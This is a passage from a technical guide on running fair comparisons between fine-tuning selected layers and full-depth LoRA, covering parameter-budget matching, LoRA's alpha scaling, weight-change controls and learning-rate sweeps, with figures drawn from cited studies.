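| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120r | 4.2 million |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192r | 16.8 million |
| MLP gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432r | 58.7 million |
| MLP up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432r | 58.7 million |
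| MLP down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432r | 58.7 million |
| One layer | | | 81,920r | 218.1 million |

At rank r, LoRA adds 81,920r trainable parameters per layer, so the total depends only on the number of layers times the rank. Full-depth LoRA at rank 8 has 81,920 × 8 × 32 = 20,971,520 trainable parameters, the same number as eight layers at rank 32.

Fully training eight layers changes about 1.74 billion parameters, a little less than the 2 billion in the running example, because about a billion of this model's parameters sit outside the layers, mostly in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Full-depth LoRA would need rank 666 to match that count, a rank nobody would use in practice. Better controls for a fully trained arm are other sets of eight fully trained layers, or a random mask that leaves a quarter of the weights in every layer trainable.

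The LoRA rank alone doesn't determine the number of trainable parameters, because LoRA software differs in which matrices it adapts. PyTorch's *lora_llama3_8b* function, which builds Llama 3 8B with LoRA, leaves out the MLP matrices by default, and the user has to list which attention matrices to adapt. Listing only the query and value matrices gives 3,407,872 trainable parameters at rank 8, about a sixth of the count when all seven attention and MLP matrices are adapted.

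The layer-rank product also stops working when layers differ in shape. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the Qwen 3.5 models as "dense + GDN", where GDN stands for gated DeltaNet, a substitute for ordinary attention. In a network with mixed layers, two random subsets of eight layers can have different budgets. The researcher should count parameters matrix by matrix and draw the same number of layers of each type as the targeted set contains. For any model, the safest figure to publish is the number of trainable parameters that the training program reports.

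### Matching in both directions

If the original comparison used rank 8 in both arms, the researcher can equalise the budgets by raising the rank in the eight targeted layers to 32 or by lowering the rank in the full-depth arm to 2.

| Budget | Rank in eight layers | Rank in all 32 layers | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 32 | 8 | 20,971,520 |
| Smaller | 8 | 2 | 5,242,880 |

A careful study runs both rows, because each match moves one arm away from its usual setting. At rank 2, the full-depth arm may have too few trainable parameters in each matrix to learn the task, and it would then lose for a reason unrelated to which layers the attribution picked. At rank 32, the targeted arm may overfit a small dataset. If the targeted arm wins at both budgets, neither problem is a likely explanation. If it wins only at the smaller budget, concentrating the parameters probably helps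 when there are few of them.

The four runs also show whether the parameter budget affects performance. If training eight layers at rank 32 does no better than training them at rank 8, the number of trainable parameters in those layers is not limiting the arm's performance.

The two directions can give conflicting results. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, ran this design on Llama-3.1-8B. One measure tested the use of a newly taught word in new contexts. At the larger budget, full-depth LoRA scored 76.4 per cent and the early layers 51.1 per cent. At the smaller budget, full-depth LoRA scored 52.9 per cent and the early layers 64.2 per cent. The scores varied widely over three seeds.

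Matching parameter budgets doesn't always shrink a gain. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, training eight layers at rank 16 scored 2.2 points higher than full-depth LoRA at the same rank, which has a larger budget. Full-depth LoRA at rank 4 nearly matches the eight-layer budget, with a layer-rank product of 112 against 128, and it scored more than ten points lower than the eight-layer run. So the unequal budgets don't explain the 2.2-point gain, and the gap is much larger when the budgets are nearly equal, although rank 4 may have needed different training settings. Matching the larger budget instead would require rank 56 in the eight layers.

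Ranks are whole numbers, so an exact match isn't always possible with the same rank in every layer. For example, matching a layer-rank product of 256 with ten layers would require rank 25.6 in each. The researcher can round down, so that the error favours the baseline, or use rank 26 in six layers and 25 in four. In adapter configuration files on Hugging Face, `layers_to_transform` lists the adapted layers, and `rank_pattern` and `alpha_pattern` allow exceptions to the common rank and α. Publishing that file lets readers check the count.

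### What happens to the scaling factor

LoRA multiplies the product $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, so changing the rank can change the strength of the update as well as the number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for this factor, which is that doubling the rank adds terms to $BA$ and would roughly double its size, and dividing by $r$ cancels that growth. On that reasoning, a researcher can hold $\alpha$ fixed and try several ranks without re-tuning the learning rate. But the guide also lists $\alpha = r$ and $\alpha = 2r$ as common practice, and both keep $\alpha/r$ constant, so the factor no longer offsets the growth of $BA$ with rank.

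The choice of rule matters a lot in a matched comparison. All three rules below give a multiplier of 2 at rank 8:

| Rule for α | Multiplier at rank 2 | At rank 8 | At rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 16 at every rank | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| α grows with the square root of the rank | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| α = 2r | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With α fixed at 16, the targeted arm at rank 32 has a quarter of the multiplier that the full-depth arm has at rank 8. With α = 2r, the two multipliers are equal, but the best learning rates probably aren't. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed LoRA with the standard starting values (random $A$, zero $B$). If the multiplier is proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$, their result for the best learning rate $\eta$ in a model of fixed width is

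$$\eta \propto r^{-(1-\gamma)/2}.$$

A constant multiplier means $\gamma = 0$, so going from rank 8 to rank 32 halves the best learning rate. With fixed α, the multiplier is proportional to $1/r$, so $\gamma = 1$ and the best rate stays the same. The paper's runs on Llama-3.2-1B followed both patterns, though with the $1/r$ multiplier, training diverged at rates only slightly above the best one. The derivation assumes that only one LoRA layer is trained, so it doesn't show how the best rate depends on the number of trained layers, which two-way matching changes along with the rank.

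Kalajdzievski derived the square-root rule in 2023 to keep training stable as the rank grows. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that the best α does grow roughly with the square root of the rank, but that its usual values are far too small. The paper also disputes Hu and colleagues' remark that tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. If one step changes the two LoRA matrices by $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$, the weights change by

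$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\left(B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A + \Delta B\,\Delta A\right).$$

With an optimiser like Adam, doubling the learning rate doubles $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$. The terms $B\,\Delta A$ and $\Delta B\,A$ then double, but $\Delta B\,\Delta A$ quadruples, and that term is not guaranteed to reduce the error. Doubling α doubles all three terms. In sweeps on Llama 3 models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, larger values of α reached lower losses than tuning the learning rate alone. At the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, the best α was 256 or more in all four settings.

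The benefit of a larger α increased with rank, which is a concern for a two-way match. Keeping α = 16 throughout may limit the rank-32 targeted arm more than the rank-8 baseline. A paper should at least report α and r for every arm. Repeating the matched comparison under a second rule for α would show whether the result depends on how α is set.

### Matching the size of the weight change

Two arms with the same number of trainable parameters can change their weights by very different amounts. A common measure for one layer is the relative change $\lVert\Delta W\rVert / \lVert W\rVert$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For LoRA, $\Delta W$ is the scaled product $(\alpha/r)BA$.

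*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) equalised this quantity across layers to test the common belief that fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near the output. Practitioners rely on it when they freeze early layers or put LoRA only in late ones. But late layers might change more only because they receive larger updates. The study covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most are transformers, with one state-space model (Mamba) and one recurrent network (RWKV) for contrast.

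In each run, Billa fed the same 290 texts to the model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at seven depths. The main measure, Procrustes distance, is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 (identical apart from rotation) to about 1.41 (unrelated). The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances is positive if the change grows towards the output.

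The control, called equal-step, rescales the update of each layer $l$ after every optimiser step:

$$\Delta W_l \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_l\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_l\rVert}\,\Delta W_l, \qquad \tau = 0.001.$$

This control keeps the update's direction but rescales it so that every layer moves by 0.1 per cent of its own size. Billa used it in 22 of the 240 runs, on seven of the 15 models. The other runs used ordinary updates, in variants such as a uniform learning rate, full-depth LoRA and freezing the bottom half of the layers.

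With ordinary updates, the slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs in the main analysis. With equal steps, the positive slope disappeared in some models and remained in others. The table shows two of the training objectives. SimCSE, a contrastive objective, pulls together the vectors for two versions of the same sentence and pushes apart the vectors for different sentences.

| Model | Language modelling: ordinary slope | Equal-step | SimCSE: ordinary slope | Equal-step |
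|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | not run |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | not run |

In the smaller models, the pattern depended on how the layers are built. BERT, OPT and GPT-2, which feed the attention output into the MLP, kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective, the exceptions being SimCSE on OPT and GPT-2. In Pythia and CodeGen, which run attention and MLP in parallel on the same input, the slope clearly survived only for CodeGen's two language-modelling objectives and turned negative in all four contrastive combinations. Pythia's second language-modelling objective kept a slope of 0.018,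 which Billa counts as surviving in one tally but not in another. With one seed per equal-step run, that slope is indistinguishable from zero.

This difference between designs didn't hold at larger scale. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, both kinds of model still had a positive slope for language modelling, but Pythia's slope was now larger. This result comes from only one run per model.

A vanished slope is harder to interpret than a surviving one, because under contrastive training the early layers of these models get almost no gradient, and the rescaling enlarges it to the required size. Billa suggests that the early layers then mostly follow noise. Consistent with this, SimCSE training changed the activations a tenth of the way through OPT-125m by 0.009 with ordinary updates and by 1.19, close to the maximum, with equal steps. Billa chose τ to keep the total change comparable to ordinary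 training, but 15,625 steps of 0.1 per cent add up to a path more than 15 times the norm of the weights. Much of that path must cancel out, but equal-step runs evidently altered some networks far more than ordinary training did.

The slopes also measure how much activations changed, and a layer that changes a lot isn't necessarily a good one to train. The study is relevant here mostly because it suggests that attribution scores based on past weight changes, such as one of the five measures in Fuad and Qian's ranking of layers, may partly reflect which layers the optimiser updated most strongly.

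In a comparison of targeted and random layers, the researcher can apply the rescaling to both arms with the same τ. The value of τ should shrink during training, since a model that always takes steps of fixed size can't converge. In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so a step proportional to the size of $B$ would keep it at zero. The rule therefore has to limit the change in $(\alpha/r)BA$ relative to the frozen matrix $W$.

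Researchers can also compare arms at equal weight movement without changing the training, which takes less compute. They save several checkpoints from each arm, measure how far the weights have moved at each one, and compare scores at equal distances. When the arms train different numbers of layers, researchers must specify whether they matched total distance or distance per layer. If all layers have the same norm, eight layers that each change by 1 per cent move the same total Euclidean distance as 32 layers that each change by 0.5 per cent. Matching the change per layer would let the full-depth arm move twice as far in total. Researchers should report this analysis alongside the ordinary comparison rather than replace it, because well-chosen layers might work by needing to move less, and matching the distance would hide that advantage.

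### Other differences at equal counts

When all matrices have the same rank, the MLP matrices hold 67.5 per cent of a Llama layer's LoRA parameters. They hold 81 per cent of the layer's trainable weights under full fine-tuning. An arm that adapts only the attention matrices at rank 25 has nearly the same count per layer as one that adapts all matrices at rank 8 (665,600 against 655,360), but it doesn't change the MLP blocks. If causal tracing selected eight MLP blocks, the random controls should also consist of MLP blocks. For arms that adapt both attention and MLP matrices, the paper should report a separate count for each.

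Arms with the same parameter budget can still differ in expressiveness, because a rank-r update can change a matrix's output along at most r directions. The targeted arm at rank 32 can make a more complicated change at a few depths, while the full-depth arm at rank 8 can make simpler changes at all of them. No choice of ranks removes this difference at a fixed budget, because one arm concentrates its parameters and the other spreads them out. A researcher can still check whether rank limits either arm by doubling it and seeing if the score changes. Random subsets at rank 32 don't differ from the targeted arm in this way, which is a good reason to run them beside the full-depth arm.

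Billa ran both controls in a small LoRA experiment on BERT-base and Mamba-130m, with equal parameter counts and results averaged over two seeds. One arm adapted the layers that had changed most in earlier fine-tuning, another adapted random layers, and a third adapted all layers at a lower rank. The guided layers beat random ones on all three Mamba objectives but on only one of three for BERT. Adapting all layers gave the lowest loss in five of the six cases and tied in the sixth. With only the random control, the Mamba results could have been reported as a success for guided placement, even though adapting every layer worked better.

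As a rough guide, if a forward pass through one layer takes one unit of compute, backpropagating through a frozen layer takes about one more, and the gradients of the small LoRA matrices add little. Full-depth LoRA in a 32-layer model then takes about 64 units per batch. Training eight traced layers, the lowest of which is layer 9, takes about 56 (32 forward and 24 backward), and training the last eight layers takes about 40. The arms also differ in memory, because the backward pass needs stored activations from the lowest trained layer upwards.

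The optimiser's memory depends on the parameter count. Billa estimates that training with AdamW takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state. At that rate, eight fully trained Llama layers need 28 gigabytes and 21 million LoRA parameters need about a third of a gigabyte, on top of the frozen weights. For a claim about accuracy, the arms should train on the same number of examples. For a claim about efficiency, the paper should report measured time and peak memory, and the targeted arm's figures should include tracing.

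An arm tuned with 20 trial runs has an advantage over one tuned with two, whatever their parameter counts. Tuning a shared setting on one arm can also favour that arm. Ramnauth and Scassellati, for example, chose the amount of training data using full-depth LoRA and then used that amount for every arm, which may have favoured the full-depth one. Each arm should get the same number of trials, with settings chosen on the same validation data, and the paper should report that number. The count should include trials used to develop the targeted method, which researchers often leave out once they have settled on a design.

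## Tuning the learning rate of every arm, including full-depth LoRA

Two arms that train at the same learning rate can be badly matched even if they have equal parameter budgets and numbers of trial runs. The best rate for an arm depends on which parameters it trains and how many, and on whether it changes the weights directly or through LoRA. The wrong rate can lower an arm's score by more than the four points at issue in the running example.

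### Why arms need different rates

Plain gradient descent moves each parameter by the learning rate $\eta$ times its gradient $g_i$. For a small step, the loss falls by about

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2,$$

where $S$ is the set of trained parameters. Suppose the targeted parameters have gradients ten times as large as randomly chosen ones, and both arms train the same number. At a shared rate, the first step then lowers the targeted arm's loss by 100 times as much. The random arm could catch up with a higher rate, but a shared rate rules that out, and when training ends it may simply have learned less.

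Many attribution methods are prone to this problem because they score parameters by their gradients. Tracing and ablation don't use gradients, but a block with a strong effect on the output may also contain weights to which the output is sensitive.

The gradient determines how quickly a small step lowers the loss, while the curvature limits how large the step can be. For a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda = 10$, a rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step, and a rate of 0.01 removes a tenth of the remaining distance per step. Any rate above 0.2 overshoots the minimum by more at every step, so training diverges.

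In a network, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) describes the curvature in every direction, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest one. That direction limits the rate for all the others. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, start from the classical result that the best rate is roughly inverse to this eigenvalue:

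$$\eta^* \propto \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Freezing parameters removes their rows and columns from the Hessian, and the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix can't exceed that of the full one. By this argument, training eight layers allows a learning rate at least as high as training all 32. The choice of parameters also matters, because squared gradients roughly track curvature when a model fits its data well. An arm that trains the parameters with the largest squared gradients therefore tends to keep the high-curvature directions and need a lower rate than an arm that trains a small random subset, which tends to miss them.

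The Adam optimiser weakens both effects. It divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so every parameter moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of its gradient. The loss then falls by about $\eta\sum|g_i|$ at first, and the targeted arm's advantage in the example drops from a factor of 100 to 10.

Adam's rescaling also means that the best rate no longer depends on the curvature of the original loss alone. Lee and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and compared several ways of setting LoRA's starting values. Two of them had up to 100 times the curvature of ordinary LoRA, but their best rate was only 18.2 times lower. Curvature correctly predicted which methods needed lower rates, but it was a poor guide to how much lower. Lee and colleagues measured curvature one weight matrix at a time, before any training,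 so an exact match was unlikely.

### Random parameters at their own rate

Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, showed that random selection can do well with a suitable learning rate. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on four tasks: sentiment classification (SST-2), deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), finding names in text (CoNLL-2003) and sorting questions by type (TREC-6).

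Most of their arms trained a small set of individual weights and froze the rest:

- *Random subset:* weights drawn by chance from the whole model, a form of random masking.
- *Largest task gradients:* weights with the largest squared gradients on the task's training data.
- *Combined gradients:* weights with large squared gradients on the task but smaller ones on general text. The score is $F_{\text{task}}/(1+F_{\text{general}})$, where each $F$ is an average squared gradient.
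- *Largest changes:* weights that moved most in a full fine-tuning run with a penalty on change. The researchers then reset the model and trained only those weights.
- *Biases only (BitFit):* the constants that a network adds after multiplying by a weight matrix.

The other subsets were about the same size as the set of biases. For comparison, Ploner and Akbik ran full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA, which trained 0.12 per cent as many parameters as the full model has.

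The researchers searched for the best learning rate separately for each method and task, trying values spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the best rate was at the end of the range, they widened the range and searched again. Two of the tasks had no readily available test set, so the researchers used the development set as the test set and split the training data to choose the rate. They then ran five seeds at the chosen rate.

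Ploner and Akbik also trained the output layer first, with the rest of the model frozen, and started every arm from that trained layer. The output layer is new for each task and starts from random values, so a high learning rate could help or hurt it regardless of which subset the arm trains.

| Arm | Average score | Best rate on SST-2 | Best rates over the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.9432 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 to 0.00007 |
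| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.9354 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| Combined gradients | 0.9314 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 0.0007 |
| Largest changes | 0.9313 | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.01 |
| Random subset | 0.9299 | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.007 |
| Largest task gradients | 0.9282 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Biases only | 0.9273 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 to 0.001 |

The random subset scored within 0.15 points of the best gradient-based selection and slightly above the weights with the largest task gradients. After correction for multiple comparisons, only full fine-tuning and LoRA beat it significantly. On SST-2, its best learning rate was 70 times that of the largest-gradient arm, although both arms trained the same number of weights in the same model. A researcher who tuned only the largest-gradient arm and reused its rate of 0.0001 for the random arm would have trained the random weights far below their best rate. The results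 table gives scores only at each arm's best rate, so it doesn't show how much the random arm's score would have dropped.

Ploner and Akbik attribute the difference in rates to the larger average gradients of high-scoring weights. They don't name the optimiser. Their explanation would apply directly under plain gradient descent, but under Adam it would depend on how much each weight's movement changes the output. The largest-changes arm needed rates as high as the random arm's, so a selected subset doesn't always need a low rate.

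Random and combined gradients have nearly the same average score, but their results also differ by task. On SST-2 the combined method scored 0.9431 and random 0.9342, while on TREC-6 the combined method scored 0.9644 and random 0.9720. The 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap on either task. Selection may therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others, but four tasks are too few to tell which.

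Random selection failed when the budget was very small. In a follow-up on XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual model with 279 million parameters, Ploner and Akbik trained different shares of the weights on the English name-finding task:

| Share of weights trained | Random subset | Combined gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8590 | 0.8874 |
| 0.1% | 0.9000 | 0.8962 |
| 1% | 0.9112 | 0.9081 |
| 10% | 0.9108 | 0.9135 |

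At a budget of 0.01 per cent, random selection trailed by 2.8 points, but the gap disappeared at ten times that budget. Random selection was similarly weak on RoBERTa-base at the smallest budgets. In those runs, the search picked a learning rate of 0.1 for the random arm, the highest available, and the researchers didn't extend the range. A learning rate that was still too low may therefore explain part of the failure.

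The main experiment used only RoBERTa-base, a small model by current standards, and the paper warns that the findings may not transfer to large models or harder tasks. It also selected scattered individual weights, whereas the running example selects whole layers. Every layer contains some weights with large gradients and some with small ones, so the best learning rates for targeted and random layers probably differ by much less than a factor of 70. The running example also trains about a quarter of the network, a much larger share than the budgets at which random selection failed.

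### Published LoRA gains after tuning

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on nine variants of LoRA that change its starting values, structure or optimiser. These variants don't use attribution to choose layers, but papers usually present them as they do attribution-based methods, as new methods that beat ordinary LoRA at some learning rate. The study compares the variants with ordinary LoRA on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, commonsense questions, code and instruction following.

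PiSSA, one of the variants, starts the two thin matrices from the largest components of the original weight matrix instead of a random $A$ and a zero $B$. The table shows the accuracy of PiSSA and LoRA on mathematics problems at several learning rates, for Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 with 64 examples per step. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
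| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Best rate for each method | 20.5 | 20.7 |

With each method at its best learning rate, the gap is 0.2 points. Running both at 0.00002 could put PiSSA more than four points ahead, and running both at 0.0011 could put it behind by about as much. Extra seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, since the results at each rate are fairly consistent from run to run.

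All ten methods peaked within 0.84 points of each other on Qwen3-0.6B. In the main comparisons, which tested LoRA and four variants on larger models, the gaps ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points. Lee and colleagues summarise the differences as 1 to 2 per cent, although one comparison at rank 4 reached 2.15 points. The original DoRA paper reported a 37.2 per cent improvement on commonsense reasoning for its variant, which learns the size and direction of the weights separately. In the tuned comparison across ranks on Gemma, DoRA led ordinary LoRA by at most 1.1 points. That comparison used different models and tasks, so it isn't a replication.

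The study also surveyed 64 papers that proposed LoRA variants, and classed the learning rate of the ordinary LoRA baseline as fixed in 46 of them. To count as tuned, a paper had to try at least three rates for that baseline on at least one text-generating language model. Tuning only the proposed method didn't count. Some papers that did tune the baseline reported only its final score, so readers can't tell whether the search range included the best rate.

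These results don't show that every improvement to LoRA disappears after tuning. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, a variant they didn't test, whose paper reported a gain of about 2 per cent after its own learning-rate sweep. They also kept the learning-rate schedule and several other settings fixed. Each method's peak is its best test accuracy across all the rates tried, so it is slightly optimistic, but this bias should be similar for methods with similar grids.

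### Full-depth LoRA at its own rate

A researcher who copies the learning rate from full fine-tuning can easily run full-depth LoRA at a poor rate. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, swept the rate separately for every condition and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A formula fitted to sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. The *lora primer* in the company's documentation describes keeping the full fine-tuning rate as a common mistake.

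A poorly chosen learning rate can make full-depth LoRA look much weaker than it is. In Lee and colleagues' Gemma experiment, LoRA scored 20.5 per cent at its best rate and 13.2 per cent at a tenth of that rate. A targeted method that beats full-depth LoRA by four points at the lower rate may have beaten only an undertrained model.

The ratio of ten shouldn't replace the sweep, though. Ploner and Akbik's best rates for LoRA were 14 to 50 times those for full fine-tuning, depending on the task. The ratio also depends on training length. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and the same learning rate changes the output more as $B$ grows. Thinking Machines found preliminary evidence for a ratio of about 15 in runs of roughly 100 steps or fewer. The article doesn't fully explain the ratio of ten. One theoretical argument predicts the model's hidden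 size divided by $2\alpha$, or 64 for Llama-3.1-8B at the article's setting of $\alpha = 32$, but the measured ratio stayed near ten across models.

Changing the rank to match budgets can also change the best learning rate, by an amount that depends on how $\alpha$ is set. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha = r$, which keeps the LoRA multiplier at 1, and found that the best rate at rank 4 was 5.6 times the best rate at rank 256. The scaling rule that Chen and colleagues derived for LoRA predicts a factor of $\sqrt{256/4} = 8$. Lee and colleagues tested rates 1.78 times apart, so the measured and predicted factors differ by less than one step of the grid. Thinking Machines kept $\alpha$ fixed, for which the rule predicts no change, and the best rate varied by a factor of less than two between ranks 4 and 512. A researcher can use the rule to centre the sweep at each rank.

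Even with a well-tuned learning rate, a full-depth LoRA baseline will be weak if it adapts the wrong matrices. Hu and colleagues originally recommended applying LoRA only to the attention matrices, and many later papers did so. Thinking Machines compared attention-only and MLP-only LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B with nearly equal budgets. The attention-only arm, at rank 256, had 0.25 billion trainable parameters and learned less well than the MLP-only arm, which had 0.24 billion at rank 128. Adding attention to the MLP arm gave no benefit. The same pattern appeared in a smaller supervised experiment and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

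This comparison concerns the type of matrix, since each arm covered the full depth of the network. Matrix type matters when evaluating tracing because tracing often selects MLP blocks. LoRA in eight traced MLP blocks might beat attention-only LoRA in all 32 layers because MLP matrices are better to adapt, even if the tracing added nothing. The full-depth baseline should therefore adapt both the attention and MLP matrices. When the targeted arm adapts only MLP matrices, a second baseline should adapt only the MLP matrices in every layer.

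Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, given suitable learning rates and enough rank. Its supervised experiments measured loss, so benchmark accuracy could behave differently. Ploner and Akbik found a small gap in average score between rank-4 LoRA (0.9354) and full fine-tuning (0.9432). Rank-64 LoRA averaged 0.9386, which closes about two fifths of that gap. A low-rank baseline may therefore understate what full-depth LoRA can do, even at its best learning rate. If the targeted arm beats only low-rank LoRA, a paper can claim efficiency at that budget but shouldn't claim to beat LoRA in general.

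### Attribution-scaled rates against a uniform rate

Some methods train every layer but scale each layer's learning rate by its attribution score. Suppose the researchers in the running example train the eight traced layers at twice a base rate $\eta$ and the other 24 at a quarter of it. The obvious baseline trains all 32 layers at $\eta$, but this uniform rate isn't necessarily equivalent to the scaled ones. The mean multiplier is

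$$\frac{8 \times 2 + 24 \times 0.25}{32} = 0.69,$$

while the root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 \times 2^2 + 24 \times 0.25^2}{32}} = 1.02.$$

Under Adam, each parameter moves by roughly its own learning rate at each step. If all layers are the same size, the Euclidean length of the whole step therefore depends on the root mean square of the layers' learning rates, and a uniform rate of $1.02\eta$ gives steps as long as the scaled arm's. If the loss is equally sensitive to every layer, however, the initial decrease in loss depends on the mean learning rate, and the matching uniform rate is $0.69\eta$. That matching rate is higher if the traced layers are more sensitive than the rest. No uniform rate matches the scaled arm in every respect, so the researcher has to tune the uniform rate.

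If the uniform arm's untuned learning rate $\eta$ is too low for this model, the scaled arm may win because eight of its layers train at $2\eta$, and if $\eta$ is too high, because 24 of its layers train at $0.25\eta$. In either case, a better uniform rate might do just as well. The sweep for the uniform arm should therefore run at least from $0.25\eta$ to $2\eta$, and the scaled arm needs its own sweep over the base rate.

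Even if the scores are scaled so that the multipliers average 1, the scaled arm can take longer steps than a uniform arm at the same base rate. If the multipliers' standard deviation equals their mean, which can easily happen when a few layers dominate the attribution, their root mean square is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the steps are about 41 per cent longer.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can add another difference. The usual implementation of AdamW shrinks weights in proportion to the learning rate, so weights in the traced layers in the example would shrink eight times as fast as those in the other layers. Turning weight decay off in both arms removes this difference. If the method relies on weight decay, the researcher can adjust its strength in each layer to keep the shrinkage equal.

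A tuned uniform rate tests whether different rates for different layers are useful, but it can't show whether the attribution assigned them well. To test the assignment, the researcher shuffles the multipliers, giving the doubled rate to eight random layers and the quarter rate to the rest. Every shuffled arm has the same mean, root mean square and maximum rate as the targeted arm, so the rank test works as it does for random layer subsets. Another control is a schedule that depends only on depth, such as the falling rates in the study of layer-wise decay against memorisation. If it performs as well as the targeted arm, the researcher can get the same gain without calculating attribution scores.

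The scaled arm also has more settings to tune. Someone may try multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, then 2 and 0.25, then 4 and 0.1, with a learning rate sweep for each. The uniform arm has no multipliers, so it should get the same number of extra runs, either on a finer grid of learning rates or with more seeds near its best rate.

### Running the sweep

The following procedure covers all the arms:

1. For each arm, choose a set of learning rates with a constant ratio between neighbours, centred on the best available guess for that arm. The guess for LoRA might be ten times the guess for full fine-tuning.
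2. Give every arm the same number of runs. Seven rates spaced by a factor of about 3.2 cover three orders of magnitude.
3. If the best rate is the highest or lowest tested, extend the grid in that direction until a score beyond the best one is lower.
4. Choose the rate on validation data, train again with new seeds, and score those final runs once on the test set.

A logarithmic grid is efficient because proportional differences between learning rates matter more than absolute ones. Adding 0.00001 to the learning rate doubles the size of each update if the rate was 0.00001, but increases it by only about 1% if the rate was 0.00101. Lee and colleagues used four rates per factor of ten. A researcher with less compute can begin with two per factor of ten and add more near the best-performing rate.

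Extending one arm's learning-rate grid gives it more runs than the others, but runs at rates that are clearly too low give it little advantage because they have almost no chance of producing its best score. Several runs near the peak can help an arm through luck, as can trying several numbers of layers, but training again with new seeds removes this bias from the final score. To keep the number of trials equal, the other arms can use the same number of extra runs to search more finely around their own peaks.

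Sweeping seven learning rates for each of 19 random layer subsets takes 133 runs. A researcher can reduce this by first sweeping all seven rates on only the targeted set and two random sets, which takes 21 runs. The researcher then picks three rates that cover the best values found and trains the targeted set and all 19 random sets at each, which takes another 60 runs, for a total of 81. The rank test uses each set's result at the rate with its best validation score, so every set has the same chance of getting a good rate. If several sets do best at the lowest or highest of the three rates, the researcher should add another rate for every set.

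The sweep should use the same batch size (examples per step) and training length as the final run. In Lee and colleagues' Gemma experiments, LoRA's best rate rose from 0.0002 with 16 examples per step to 0.0011 with 128. The best rate fell by a factor of 3.1 when the training set grew from 5,000 to 395,000 examples, so a sweep on a small sample of the data could give a rate too high for the full run. The batch size itself is also worth checking, because Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

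If there isn't enough compute to tune everything, the learning rate should be tuned first. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with PiSSA, changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.00002 raised accuracy to 16.1 per cent at best. Tuning the learning rate brought accuracy to about 20.6 per cent at any of three fixed batch sizes.

The paper should plot each arm's score against the learning rate as well as report the final test scores, because two methods with the same peak score may differ in how precisely they need tuning. On Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 0.0011, PiSSA still scored 27.8 per cent on mathematics and 26.9 per cent on code, while each of the other methods fell close to zero on at least one of the two. A practitioner who can do only one run might reasonably prefer the more tolerant method, so the paper can present tolerance as an advantage without claiming a better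 peak.

If the claim is about retention, the plot should also show performance on the earlier abilities. A lower learning rate usually changes the weights less, so an arm may appear to preserve more of the original model only because it trained at a lower rate. Before the sweep, the researcher should choose one rule for picking the rate in every arm, either the highest target accuracy overall or the highest among rates that meet a minimum level of retention.

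## Separating the effect of targeting from the effect of regularisation

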